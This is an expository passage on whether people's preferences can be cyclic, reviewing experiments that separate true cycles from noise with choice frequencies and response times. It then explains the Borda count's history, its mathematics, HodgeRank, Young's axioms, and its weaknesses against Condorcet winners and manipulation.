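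Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that anyone's preferences cycle, but their test would miss many cycles. Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but picks the wrong option 35% of the time. Each preference probability around the cycle is 0.65, and the three add up to 1.95, which is under the test's limit of 2, so she passes. She would fail only if she made mistakes on fewer than a third of her choices. To check the test's sensitivity, they simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of preference probabilities, and the test rejected 76.6% of them. But all 1,000 sets broke the test's limits by design, so this figure doesn't apply to noisy cycles that stay within them.

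People who have a ranking can also fail the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of someone who always ranks three options x, y, z, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. The sum around the cycle is then 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. So we can't tell whether someone's preferences are cyclic or only noisy from how often they choose each option, unless we also make assumptions about their mistakes.

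### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna thought that researchers had rarely found cycles because they had tried the wrong gambles. They designed new ones from examples like the three portfolios above and gave 11 sets of three to 100 students, who chose between every pair twice, with other tasks in between. Each gamble had three equally likely outcomes. The set that produced the most cycles was:

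| | Outcomes | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| **Favorite** | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| **Safe** | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| **Long shot** | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

The first time, 59 of the 100 students chose the safe option over the favorite, the long shot over the safe option, and the favorite over the long shot. This is the opposite of the portfolio cycle, so the students were not simply choosing the option more likely to pay more. The second time, 42 students had the same cycle and 18 had its reverse. This set had already stood out in a small pilot, where 19 of 27 people produced cycles, so the high rate is unlikely to be a fluke.

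Across ten of the sets, the average rate of cycles was 26.5%, barely above the 25% that coin tosses would give. (The eleventh set, a control resembling gambles from earlier research, produced 6%.) The average rate is therefore poor evidence of cyclic preferences, but the repeated answers are more informative. In 366 of 1,000 cases, a student answered all three questions about a set the same way both times. If cycles came mainly from noise, they should be rare among these consistent answers, but 117 of the 366 (32%) were cycles. The 51 most consistent students also produced more cycles than the other 49, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6.

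Changing rankings can't explain the results for the set in the table. A person who draws a new ranking at random for each choice will produce a cycle at most a third of the time (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). A person with one fixed ranking could reach 50%, but only by making no mistakes on two of the pairs and choosing at random on the pair that completes the cycle. The observed rates of 59% and 60% are above both limits, though not far above 50%.

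Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to choose among all three options at once. Someone who chooses from a ranking can pick the safe option out of three only if she also ranks it above the long shot. The students picked it 48.5% of the time out of three, but only 35.5% of the time when the long shot was the only alternative. At least some of them must have valued the safe option differently depending on the alternatives. Comparing options this way can produce cycles, but the result doesn't prove that it did, because a person could rank the options consistently in pairs and still prefer a compromise when there are three.

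The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied in 2020 and 2023 with a model in which each person may have a ranking or a cycle, and each pair has its own rate of mistakes. The students answered every question twice, so he could estimate those rates from how often their two answers differed. If a person makes a mistake with probability e, her two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). The students' answers differed 31.9% of the time, which implies a mistake rate of about 20% if every pair has the same rate. A person with a ranking would then produce a particular cycle at most about 13% of the time, and would produce it both times with a probability of less than 2%. In the set with the £10 option, 26 of the 100 students produced the same cycle both times.

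According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum's 2020 analysis still found significant violations of transitivity, but not of a kind that fits Butler and Pogrebna's explanation. His 2023 article reports that most participants' choices were consistent with rankings, while 7 out of 22 showed signs of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. His replies therefore cast more doubt on the explanation, and on how many people have cyclic preferences, than on whether anyone has them.

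### Why mistakes should be slow

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add a second kind of evidence, how long people take to choose. Their test relies on more than a century of replicated findings that people make more mistakes and take longer when two options are nearly equal. Mistakes should therefore be mostly slow. If someone picks x over y more often than not, but her choices of y are quick and her choices of x are slow, we should hesitate to say that she prefers x.

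To make this precise, they assume that the strength of a person's preference between x and y varies from one occasion to the next. It is positive when she favors x and negative when she favors y, and she chooses faster the further it is from zero. Her underlying preference is the average, which can differ from what she chooses most often. If she favors x with strength 1 on 60% of occasions and y with strength 2 on the other 40%, her average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so her underlying preference is for y even though she usually chooses x.

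Let F(x,t) be the probability that, when she compares x and y, she chooses x and takes no longer than time t. It equals p(x,y) multiplied by the share of her choices of x that are that fast. The test concludes that she prefers x if

F(x,t) ≥ F(y,t)

for every time t, with a strict inequality for at least one. So whatever deadline we set, she must have chosen x at least as often as y before it. Because faster choices are stronger ones, this means that a preference for x of any given strength or more is at least as likely as an equally strong preference for y. The average must then favor x, whatever the exact shape of the noise. If y is ahead at some deadlines and x at others, the test gives no verdict.

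The adviser's case shows why this test can separate cycles from changing rankings. She prefers the alumni center to the library on two days out of three. On those days they are neighbors in her ranking, first and second or second and third. On the remaining day the library is her first choice and the alumni center her last, so she should choose the library quickly. The test is then inconclusive because the library is ahead at short deadlines. More generally, if she scores each place every day, the score differences around a cycle add up to zero each day, so their averages also add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

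The researchers applied the test to two experiments that other teams had run. One of them, by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues in 2010, used a version of Tversky's gambles with prizes from $400 to $500. Two of its participants had similar cycles:

| | Choices around the cycle | Verdict of the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant 26** | $500 over $475 (55%), $475 over $450 (80%), $450 over $500 (60%) | No verdict on $450 over $500 |
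| **Participant 27** | $400 over $425 (65%), $425 over $450 (90%), $450 over $400 (60%) | Cycle |

Participants 26 and 27 both chose the last option in their cycle 60% of the time. Participant 27 chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one more often than not at every deadline. Participant 26's preference for the $450 gamble over the $500 one did not hold at every deadline, so noise could explain the apparent cycle. Their cycles also ran in opposite directions. When the difference between gambles was small, participant 26 took the bigger prize, as Tversky's theory predicts, while participant 27 took the better chance.

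The other experiment, by Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues in 2015, had 60 participants, who each made 960 choices. The results for both were:

| Average per participant | Davis-Stober (60 people) | Kalenscher (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Loops of gambles with a verdict on every pair | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Of these, loops that were cycles | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Majority cycles among all loops | 20.8% | 15.4% |
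| Of these, cycles that the test confirmed | 19.2% | 39.6% |

A loop is any closed chain of gambles that a person could have cyclic preferences about. Among loops where the test was conclusive for every pair, preferences were cyclic in 19.2% in the first experiment and 13.8% in the second. The test confirmed only a minority of the cycles in people's majority choices. It didn't show that the rest were noise, because it was inconclusive for at least one pair in each of them. Individuals varied widely in how often their preferences were cyclic, from 2% to 40% of loops in the first experiment and from none to 50% in the second.

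These percentages are hard to interpret because loops overlap, so a single unusual preference can create many cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues give an extreme example with 102 ranked options. Reversing one preference between options two places apart creates one cycle, while reversing the preference between the first and last options creates 100. The share of loops that are cycles is therefore a poor measure of how far a person is from having a ranking.

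In many of the most common cycles, people made a series of small trades and then reversed them with one large trade. The most common cycle in the Davis-Stober experiment involved an 11/24 chance of $20.35, a 10/24 chance of $21.62 and a 9/24 chance of $22.89. People twice gave up $1.27 in prize money for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, but then preferred the $22.89 gamble to the $20.35 one. This cycle appeared in 28 of the 48 cases where the test was conclusive for all three pairs. None of the ten most common cycles came from a second set of gambles, whose prizes were further apart.

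### How conclusive is the response-time test?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive and write that no model of rankings and noise can explain the cycles they found. That is true of the mathematical result, which assumes we know a person's exact probabilities and response times. But the experiments provide only a limited number of choices per pair, and the researchers count a preference as revealed whenever the estimated difference between the two sides of the inequality never changes sign, with no margin for sampling error.

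A simple calculation suggests that this matters. Suppose that someone has no preference between two gambles and chooses at random 20 times, at speeds that have nothing to do with the choice. If we go through the choices from fastest to slowest, one gamble or the other will never fall behind with probability

2 × C(20,10) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.35

where C(20,10) is the number of ways to pick 10 choices out of 20. The test would then report a preference that doesn't exist about a third of the time. (The researchers smooth the response times first, so the exact figure would differ somewhat.) Someone with a ranking and a near tie between her first and last options could therefore appear to have a confirmed cycle. This can't account for every result, but some of the confirmed cycles are probably false.

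The test also works only if people decide faster when their preference is stronger. If the adviser took equally long to decide every day, the test would wrongly indicate a cycle, because each majority choice would be ahead at every deadline. This link is well established on average, but the conclusion requires it to hold for each person and each pair. Fatigue is an unlikely cause of the cycles, because their rate was about the same in the first and second halves of the sessions in both experiments. In the Davis-Stober experiment, a four-second time limit also made no significant difference.

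### How many people have cyclic preferences?

The Kalenscher experiment shows how much the answer depends on the method, because four teams have analyzed the same 30 people:

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 18 people with cycles, 12 without |
| Brown and colleagues | 7 with strong evidence of cycles, 14 with strong evidence of transitivity, 9 unclear |
| Ranyard and colleagues | 14 whose choices best fit a model that predicts cycles |
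| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Cycles in 13.8% of the loops with a verdict, on average |

Ranyard and colleagues reviewed seven experiments with Tversky's gambles or close variants. For each person, they fitted a model in which the tendency to take the bigger prize changes steadily with the number of steps between the gambles. For 42 of 129 people, the version of the model that fit best was one in which the preference switches partway, which produces a cycle. They regard a third of these 42 cases as inconclusive because a model without cycles also fits.

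Three of the seven experiments reported full results only for selected participants, so the other four give a better estimate. A model with cycles best fit 31 of their 82 participants (38%). Earlier analyses by other researchers had also found strong evidence against transitivity for 14 of the 82 (17%). Many of the people without cycles seemed to look at only one attribute. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, 8 of the 18 students made choices consistent with almost always taking the better chance or almost always taking the bigger prize. A person who does that can't have a cycle, because she is ordering the gambles by one number.

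Some people therefore probably have cyclic preferences about some gambles. The strongest evidence is that people repeat the same cycle more often than mistakes would predict, and that researchers can design gambles that make this happen. Researchers still disagree about how many people have such preferences. Most analyses find cycles in only a minority of people, although Kalenscher and colleagues found them in 18 of 30 participants. Researchers also disagree about the cause, since people have produced cycles both in the direction that Tversky predicted and in the opposite one.

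We can't infer from these rates how common cycles are in everyday decisions, because the researchers chose gambles that they expected to produce cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list studies that report cycles in choices between consumer products and between sums of money at different dates, but they describe the evidence as weaker for medical treatments and sexual partners. *Dataset from an experiment on transitivity* (Guadalupe-Lanas, Artola-Jarrín and Cruz-Cárdenas, 2025) provides data on how people choose between goods when they have no budget limit, when prices change, and when their income falls. To separate cycles from noise in such choices, researchers would need to ask each person the same questions many times, which is easier with gambles than with purchases.

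## How does the Borda count pick a winner when preferences cycle?

A person or group whose preferences cycle may still have to choose something, and the Borda count gives them a way to do it. In its usual form, each voter ranks all the options, and an option gets one point for every option below it on each ballot. With four options, first place is worth 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. The option with the most points in total wins.

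The 100 people from the first section, whose rankings fit the four-option table, can serve as the voters. Here is one way to add D to their rankings, with the points that each group of voters gives:

| Voters | Ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A, D, B, C | 90 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 25 | B, C, A, D | 25 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| 15 | A, B, C, D | 45 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 15 | C, B, A, D | 15 | 30 | 45 | 0 |
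| 10 | C, D, A, B | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | C, A, B, D | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| **100** | **Total** | **195** | **170** | **155** | **80** |

A wins, although 55 of the 100 voters rank C above A. Those 55 voters give C 80 more points than A, but the other 45 give A 120 more points than C, mostly because 30 of them rank A first and C last.

### Where the rule came from

The German churchman Nicholas of Cusa proposed this way of counting in 1433, while he was at the Council of Basel. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim describe the proposal in a chapter of *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto, 2008). Cusa wanted the princes who elected the future Holy Roman Emperor to rank all the candidates in secret. He suggested that they all use the same ink and identical pens so that nobody could recognize their marks. In his example with ten candidates, each prince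 gives 1 point to the least suitable, 2 to the next, and so on up to 10 for the best. A priest then draws the ballots from a sack and reads them out, and a teller adds up the points. Cusa claimed that no one could find a more perfect method.

The Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull may have had the same idea 150 years earlier. In his novel *Blanquerna*, nuns elect an abbess by voting on every pair of candidates. With nine candidates there are 36 pairs, and the winner is the one with "the most votes in the most compartments". McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, take this to mean the most votes across all pairs, which would make it a Borda count. They admit that it could also mean the most pairs won, which is a different rule. Cusa had probably not read the novel, though his library had another work by Llull that describes a different election procedure.

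The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and navigator, who published it in 1784. Borda said he had already presented it to the Royal Academy of Sciences in 1770, but the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) reports that no archival evidence of this has emerged. Barnett notes in *The French Connection* that Borda called his method "election by order of merit". The Academy's successor adopted it in 1795 and used it to elect Napoleon as a member. In 1800 Napoleon asked for a review of the voting system. Pierre Daunou, who had recommended Borda's method five years earlier, wrote the review, which the MAA describes as very critical of the method.

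### Why points on ballots equal wins in pairs

Borda wanted to show that the candidate with the most first places can be the wrong one. De Grazia (1953), in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, translated his memoir, which has an example with 21 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, A |
| 1 | A, B, C |

A has the most first places, with eight, but the other 13 voters rank A last. Borda gave 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, so C wins with 47 points, ahead of B with 42 and A with 37.

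He then recounted the same ballots as a separate election for each pair of candidates. C beats both A and B, and B beats A, each time by 13 votes to 8. Over each candidate's two elections, C gets 26 votes, B gets 21 and A gets 16. Each total is 21 lower than in the first count, so the order is the same.

Borda proved that this always happens. A candidate with x first places, y second places and z third places gets 3x + 2y + z points. In the separate elections, a voter who ranks the candidate first votes for them twice, a voter who ranks them second does so once, and a voter who ranks them third never does, so the candidate gets 2x + y votes in total. The difference, x + y + z, is the number of voters, so it is the same for every candidate. If the three places are worth 2, 1 and 0 points instead of 3, 2 and 1, the two totals are equal. The same reasoning works for any number of options, since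 a voter who ranks an option above k others gives it k points and would also vote for it in k of the pairs.

The equality depends on the equal steps between places. Borda justified these steps by saying that if a voter ranks B between A and C, we have no reason to think B is closer to one than to the other. De Grazia treats this as an assumption. It is questionable, because a voter may think A and B are both excellent and C terrible. But counting in pairs gives a separate reason for equal steps. Suppose the rankings in one two-voter electorate are A, B, C and C, B, A, and those in another are B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pair is tied in both electorates, so their preference matrices are identical. But A has one first place and one last place in the first electorate, and two second places in the second. A rule that uses only the preference matrix must give A the same total in both, so second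 place must be worth the average of first and last. The same argument applies to any three neighboring places on a longer ballot.

### A score that needs no ballots

Borda started from ballots and worked out the results for each pair. We can also start from the pairs and never ask anyone for a ranking. An option's Borda score is its average probability of being preferred to the other options. With n options, the score of option i is

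B(i) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ p(i,j)

where the sum covers every option j other than i. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, describe it as the probability that i wins against an opponent chosen at random, with each of the others equally likely. In the running example, the scores are:

| Option | Average | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.90) / 3 | 0.650 |
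| **B** | (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 | 0.567 |
| **C** | (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.70) / 3 | 0.517 |
| **D** | (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30) / 3 | 0.267 |

These are the ballot totals divided by 300, because each option faced three opponents in front of 100 voters. A is the Borda winner. It loses narrowly to C, but it beats D by much more than B or C does, and the score counts the size of every win and loss. (A owes its first place to D, since B would win if D were not an option.)

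The formula also works for preferences that no set of ranked ballots could produce. No mixture of rankings can match the choices of the student's second adviser in the first section, but those choices still give Borda scores of 0.80 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.20 for C. The formula even works for a person who always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because she can choose between the options in each pair even though she can't honestly rank all three.

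### There is always a winner, but there may be several

Wu and colleagues call the Borda winner "always well-defined", whatever the preference probabilities are. This is true in the sense that at least one option in a finite set must have the highest score, even when there is no Condorcet winner.

But several options can share the highest score. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.60. Each option then beats one rival with probability 0.60 and the other with probability 0.40, so all three score 0.50. The scores would be the same if the three probabilities were 0.99, or if people chose by tossing a coin, so the Borda count can't distinguish a strong symmetric cycle from complete indifference. Condorcet's three voters also produce a tie, with 3 points for each option.

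Other rules can't avoid this tie without favoring an option for some outside reason. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the preference matrix stays the same, so a rule that uses only the matrix and treats all options alike can choose one of them only at random. For church elections, Cusa proposed breaking ties by an outside reason, seniority, and in a later version he preferred candidates from the local chapter to those from the wider diocese. He expected ties to be very rare.

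Exact ties are rare when preference probabilities can take any value. If p(A,B) in the symmetric cycle were 0.61 instead of 0.60, A would be the only winner, with a score of 0.505. Jamieson and colleagues assume a single winner. That is reasonable for the true probabilities, but A's lead of 0.005 would be hard to detect from a sample of comparisons.

### The closest scores to the data

The Borda count also has a geometric meaning, which shows what it leaves out. Let the margin of i over j be p(i,j) − 0.5, which is positive if i usually wins. Suppose we give each option i a score s(i) and use the difference s(i) − s(j) to predict the margin. When preferences cycle, no scores can predict every margin correctly, so we usually choose the scores that minimize the sum of the squared errors, a method called least squares.

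Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed that if every pair counts equally, the answer is the Borda count. At the minimum, the errors in each option's predictions must add up to zero, since otherwise we could improve the fit by raising or lowering its score. The predicted margins of each option must therefore have the same sum as its real ones. Only differences between scores matter, so we can also require that all the scores add up to zero. The predicted margins of option i then sum to n × s(i), and so

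s(i) = (1/n) × Σ [p(i,j) − 0.5] = ((n − 1)/n) × (B(i) − 0.5)

With four options, each score is three quarters of the distance between the Borda score and 0.5. This gives 0.1125 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.0125 for C and −0.175 for D. (Jiang and colleagues define the margin as p(i,j) − p(j,i), which doubles all these numbers but changes nothing else.) The predictions are:

| Pair | Real margin | Predicted margin | Remainder |
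|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| A over C | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| A over D | 0.40 | 0.2875 | 0.1125 |
| B over C | 0.20 | 0.0375 | 0.1625 |
| B over D | 0.10 | 0.225 | −0.125 |
| C over D | 0.20 | 0.1875 | 0.0125 |

The scores predict that A beats C by 0.10, but A loses to C by 0.05. The other five predictions at least have the right winner.

The Borda count discards the remainders in the last column, because each option's remainders add up to zero and so don't affect its average. For example, A does better than predicted against B (by 0.0375) and D (by 0.1125), but worse against C (by 0.15). Jiang and colleagues call this part of the data cyclic. They named their method HodgeRank after Hodge theory, the branch of mathematics this two-way split comes from.

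### How much does the Borda count discard?

The size of the remainder shows how well any set of scores can describe the preferences. Jiang and colleagues call it a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking and measure it by dividing the sum of the squared remainders by the sum of the squared margins. In the running example this is 0.07875 / 0.2625, so the Borda count discards 30% of the variation. For six Netflix movies, which Jiang and colleagues compared by how often the same customer rated one above another in the same month, the share was only 0.30%.

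A remainder doesn't prove that there is a cycle, just as a nonzero sum of log-odds doesn't. Scores for A, B and D alone would also leave a remainder, even though these three options have a ranking. The 30% includes such mismatches as well as the cycle.

Even when the remainder is small, parts of the ranking can be unreliable, because large, consistent differences between good and bad options can hide a cycle among the good ones. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for caviar, foie gras and truffles but nearly all prefer them to hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza.

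Jiang and colleagues therefore also check the options three at a time. They add up the margins around each triple and divide by three to get the cyclic part, then compare it with the gap that the scores predict between two of the options. If the cyclic part is larger, the order of those two is doubtful. Among the six movies, this happened only for *Witness* and *October Sky*, in two different triples, where the cyclic part was about four times the predicted gap. These two movies also switched order when the researchers used a different measure of preference.

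In the running example, A beats B by 0.10, B beats C by 0.20, and C beats A by 0.05. These margins add up to 0.35, so the cyclic part is about 0.117 per pair. The scores predict smaller gaps: 0.0625 between A and B, 0.0375 between B and C, and 0.10 between A and C. For the triples that include D, the cyclic part is at most 0.10 per pair, while D is at least 0.1875 behind every other option. D's last place therefore passes the test, but the order of A, B and C fails it. More data would not help, because these are the exact probabilities. A has the best average, but a ranking poorly describes how the top three compare with one another.

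The least-squares result also depends on how we measure a preference. Jiang and colleagues allow other measures, including the log-odds from the Bradley-Terry model, which give more weight to probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose X and Y tie each other and face the same two opponents. X beats one of them 99% of the time and ties the other, while Y beats both 80% of the time. Y has the higher average probability of winning, but X has the higher total log-odds, 4.60 against 2.77. In the running example, both measures give the order A, B, C, D.

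### When some comparisons are missing

*HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) points out that the Borda count needs complete and balanced data. Cusa's proposal made the data unbalanced because a prince who was also a candidate would not get a ballot with his own name on it, to prevent him from voting for himself. Hägele and Pukelsheim imagine that all seven princes agree that one of them is the best of the ten candidates. He gets 10 points from each of the other six, or 60. If they also agree on who is second best, that candidate gets 9 points from all seven, or 63, and wins. Averaging each candidate's points over the ballots with his name on them would fix this, since the favorite would then lead by 10 to 9.

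Comparing averages can mislead when options have faced different opponents. If nobody had compared A with D in the running example, A's average would come only from B and C, its two stronger opponents. It would fall to 0.525, and B would lead with 0.567. A least-squares fit to the five remaining pairs accounts for which opponents each option has faced. It gives A a score of 0.056, B 0.050, C 0.013 and D −0.119, so A stays narrowly ahead. But the fit can estimate the missing result only from the other pairs, and its scores predict that A would beat D with probability 0.675, well below the true value of 0.90.

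## Is the Borda winner a good choice?

In the running example the Borda count chooses A, although 55% of people prefer C to A. A also would not lead without D, an option that loses to every other option. Supporters of the Borda count accept both facts because A does best on average, while critics reject the rule because of one or the other. The dispute began with Borda and Condorcet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls it unsettled. The entry names the mathematician Donald Saari and the philosopher Michael Dummett as defenders of the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams as defenders of the Condorcet winner.

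### What the Borda count guarantees

The Borda scores of any set of options average 0.5, because p(i,j) and p(j,i) add up to 1 for every pair. A Condorcet winner beats each opponent with probability above 0.5, so its Borda score is above this average. It may not be the Borda winner, but it can't come last.

The same reasoning shows that an option that loses every comparison, as D does, cannot be the Borda winner. Its score is below 0.5, so some other option must score above 0.5. Counting first places can choose such an option. In Borda's example with 21 voters, the candidate with the most first places lost to both of the others.

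The guarantee for Condorcet winners is modest. Suppose one option beats each of three others with probability 0.51, while two of those three tie with each other and always beat the remaining one. Those two each have a Borda score of 0.663, so the Condorcet winner, with 0.51, comes third out of four.

### Young's axioms

In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners from rankings that meets four conditions:

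| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Neutrality** | The names of the options make no difference. If two options swap names, they swap places in the result. |
| **Consistency** | If two separate groups have any winners in common, exactly those options win when the groups vote together. |
| **Faithfulness** | If there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins. |
| **Cancellation** | If every pair of options ties, all the options win. |

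*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) gives the corresponding axioms for the full Borda ranking, which Shmuel Nitzan and Ariel Rubinstein characterized in 1981.

The axioms imply that cycles can't affect who wins. Suppose a cycle passes once through every option, and each option beats the next by the same margin. Renaming each option as the next one leaves the results the same, so by neutrality all the options win. By consistency, adding this cycle to any other set of votes leaves the winners unchanged. The remainders from the last section, which no scores could predict, are always sums of such cycles, so they make no difference and only the Borda scores decide the winner. Faithfulness ensures that the highest score wins, not the lowest.

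Bubboloni and Gori (2022), in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*, proved that the argument also works for tables of pairwise results that don't come from ballots. Only three rules satisfy neutrality, consistency and cancellation. One chooses the options with the highest wins minus losses, one chooses those with the lowest, and one always declares a tie among all the options. Adding a very weak condition leaves only the first, which is the Borda count if people compare every pair equally often. The argument from axioms therefore applies to individuals whose own preferences cycle, as well as to groups of people with rankings.

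### The Borda winner against the Condorcet winner

Consistency sounds harmless, but no rule can satisfy it and always choose the Condorcet winner, unless it favors some options or voters over others. A group of 11 voters is enough to show this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | Q, P, R |
| 2 | P, Q, R |
| 2 | P, Q, R |
| 2 | Q, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q |

Among the first five voters, Q beats P by 3 to 2 and R by 5 to 0, so Q is the Condorcet winner. The other six voters' preferences form a symmetric cycle, so any rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally must produce a three-way tie. Q is the only winner the two groups share, so by consistency Q should win overall. But among all 11 voters, P beats Q by 6 to 5 and R by 7 to 4, which makes P the Condorcet winner. The Borda count still chooses Q, with 14 points to P's 13.

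Saari's defense of the Borda count relies on this kind of case. He argues that the last six ballots treat the three options identically and so should cancel out, as they do in a Borda count. In pairwise majorities they don't cancel, and here they turn Q's victory over P into a defeat. Risse disputes Saari's argument in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*. A defender of Condorcet can say that the six ballots are a tie only as a choice among all three options. Four of the six voters prefer P to Q, and it is odd to ignore that when deciding which of those two is better. The two sides disagree about whether R should affect that comparison.

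Another common argument is that the Borda count uses more information. *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, says that pairwise votes discard much of the information in the rankings, so a voting system that relies on them can't distinguish rational voters from irrational ones. For example, the 2-to-1 results from Condorcet's three voters would also arise if two people had the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and a third had its reverse. But the Borda count can't tell these groups apart either, since we can calculate its scores from the pairwise votes alone. It uses more information than a list of who beats whom, because it counts the size of each majority, but no more than the full preference matrix contains.

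Jamieson and colleagues give a more practical argument, using an example in which people compare ten T-shirt designs. Design 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.51, so it is the Condorcet winner. Design 2 beats design 1 with probability 0.49 and always beats the other eight. Its Borda score is 0.943, against 0.51 for design 1. Jamieson and colleagues think design 2 should clearly win.

They add that the Borda winner is less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. To be the Condorcet winner, design 1 must have a probability above 0.5 of beating each of its nine rivals, so underestimating any one of these probabilities by just over 0.01 is enough to disqualify it. The same error would change its Borda score by only about 0.001, because the score is the average of all nine. With 100 comparisons of every pair, design 1 would win a majority against all nine rivals less than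 1% of the time, while design 2 would be practically certain to have the highest Borda score.

This advantage depends on the win probabilities, however. Suppose option A beats B and C with probability 0.60 each, and B beats C with probability 0.79. A is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, but its Borda score is 0.600 and B's is 0.595. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A would win a majority against both B and C about 95% of the time, but its observed Borda score would be higher than B's only slightly more than half the time. The Borda winner is hard to identify when the top two scores are this close, whereas the difficulty of identifying the Condorcet winner comes from narrow majorities.

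### When most people's first choice loses

The Borda count can reject an option that most people rank first. Suppose 60 people rank three options in the order X, Y, Z, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 120 points, Y gets 140 and Z gets 40, so Y wins even though 60% rank X first.

The usual defense is that Y is a better compromise. Choosing Y over X moves 60 people down one place, from their first choice to their second, but moves 40 people up two places, from their last choice to their first, so the gains outweigh the losses by 80 places to 60. This is persuasive only if places measure how much people care, and the 60 might care far more about the difference between first and second than the 40 do about the difference between first and last.

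The more options there are, the larger the majority whose first choice can lose. If a majority ranks X first among n options, the worst case for X is that everyone in the majority ranks Y second, and everyone else ranks Y first and X last. Y then wins if the majority's share is below (n − 1)/n. This threshold is two thirds with three options and 90% with ten, and X always wins above it.

People who find this unacceptable can still use the Borda count for cycles by choosing the Condorcet winner when there is one and the Borda winner when there isn't. An option that most people rank first is always a Condorcet winner, so this rule never rejects it. But the rule violates consistency, as the example with 11 voters shows.

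### Removing the option that always loses

Nobody choosing among A, B, C and D would have much reason to consider D. Yet if D is no longer available, the winner changes:

| Option | Borda score with D | Borda score without D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.650 | 0.525 |
| **B** | 0.567 | 0.550 |
| **C** | 0.517 | 0.425 |

Nobody's preferences among A, B and C have changed. A falls behind B because A's biggest win was against D, with probability 0.90, while B beat D with probability only 0.60.

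When preferences cycle, some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Consider any rule that picks one of A, B and C and follows the majority when only two options are left. Whichever option it picks, one of the other two beats that option. Removing the third therefore changes the winner, even though the removed option had lost to the original winner. For example, B has the highest Borda score among the three, but if we remove C, which loses to B, A beats B.

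D, however, isn't part of any cycle, so a rule could ignore it and look only at A, B and C, as some rules in the next section do. The Borda count can also change its winner in this way when there is no cycle. If Z were not an option for the 100 people above, X would beat Y by 60 to 40.

### Near-duplicates and false rankings

Someone who controls the list of options can exploit this. Suppose Z is a copy of Y with a small flaw that everyone notices. People who prefer X to Y then rank them X, Y, Z, and the rest rank them Y, Z, X, as in the example. Y loses 40 to 60 without the copy but wins with it. More copies would let Y overcome a larger majority. Under plurality voting, where each person votes for one option, adding a similar option tends to hurt the original by splitting its votes. Under the Borda count, a slightly worse copy helps the original because it is another option that the original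 beats easily.

In the running example, suppose we add a flawed copy of B that does as well as B against the others, but everyone prefers the original to the copy. B's score would rise from 0.567 to 0.675 and A's would fall to 0.638, so B would win. Adding copies of a rival can also help B. If we instead add two exact copies of C, and people choose between identical options at random, B scores 0.62 and A scores 0.57, because B does much better than A against C. A remedy is to fix the list of options in advance or to treat near-duplicates as one option, but then somebody has to decide how similar two options must be to count as duplicates. The same difficulty arises with near-identical responses from a language model, which a later section covers.

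Voters can influence the result without adding options, by giving false rankings. The 40 people who prefer B to A can switch A and D on their ballots, which puts A last. If the 60 people who prefer A to B respond by putting B last, the winner changes again:

| Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rankings | **195** | 170 | 155 | 80 |
| B's supporters put A last | 155 | **170** | 155 | 120 |
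| Both sides put their rival last | 155 | 105 | **200** | 140 |

C wins, although 45 of the 60 people who put B last actually prefer B to C. Someone comparing pairs can mislead in the same way by claiming to prefer D to A. Borda reportedly replied that his method was meant only for honest people.

Other rules have this problem too. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, and the rule doesn't use chance, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences unless one person decides everything. The Borda count is especially easy to manipulate because a voter can lower a strong rival's score by ranking weak options above it. But if people may hold or report only Condorcet's three rankings, which together produce a cycle, nobody can gain by misreporting in a Borda count, as Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi proved in 2006.

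### Should other options matter?

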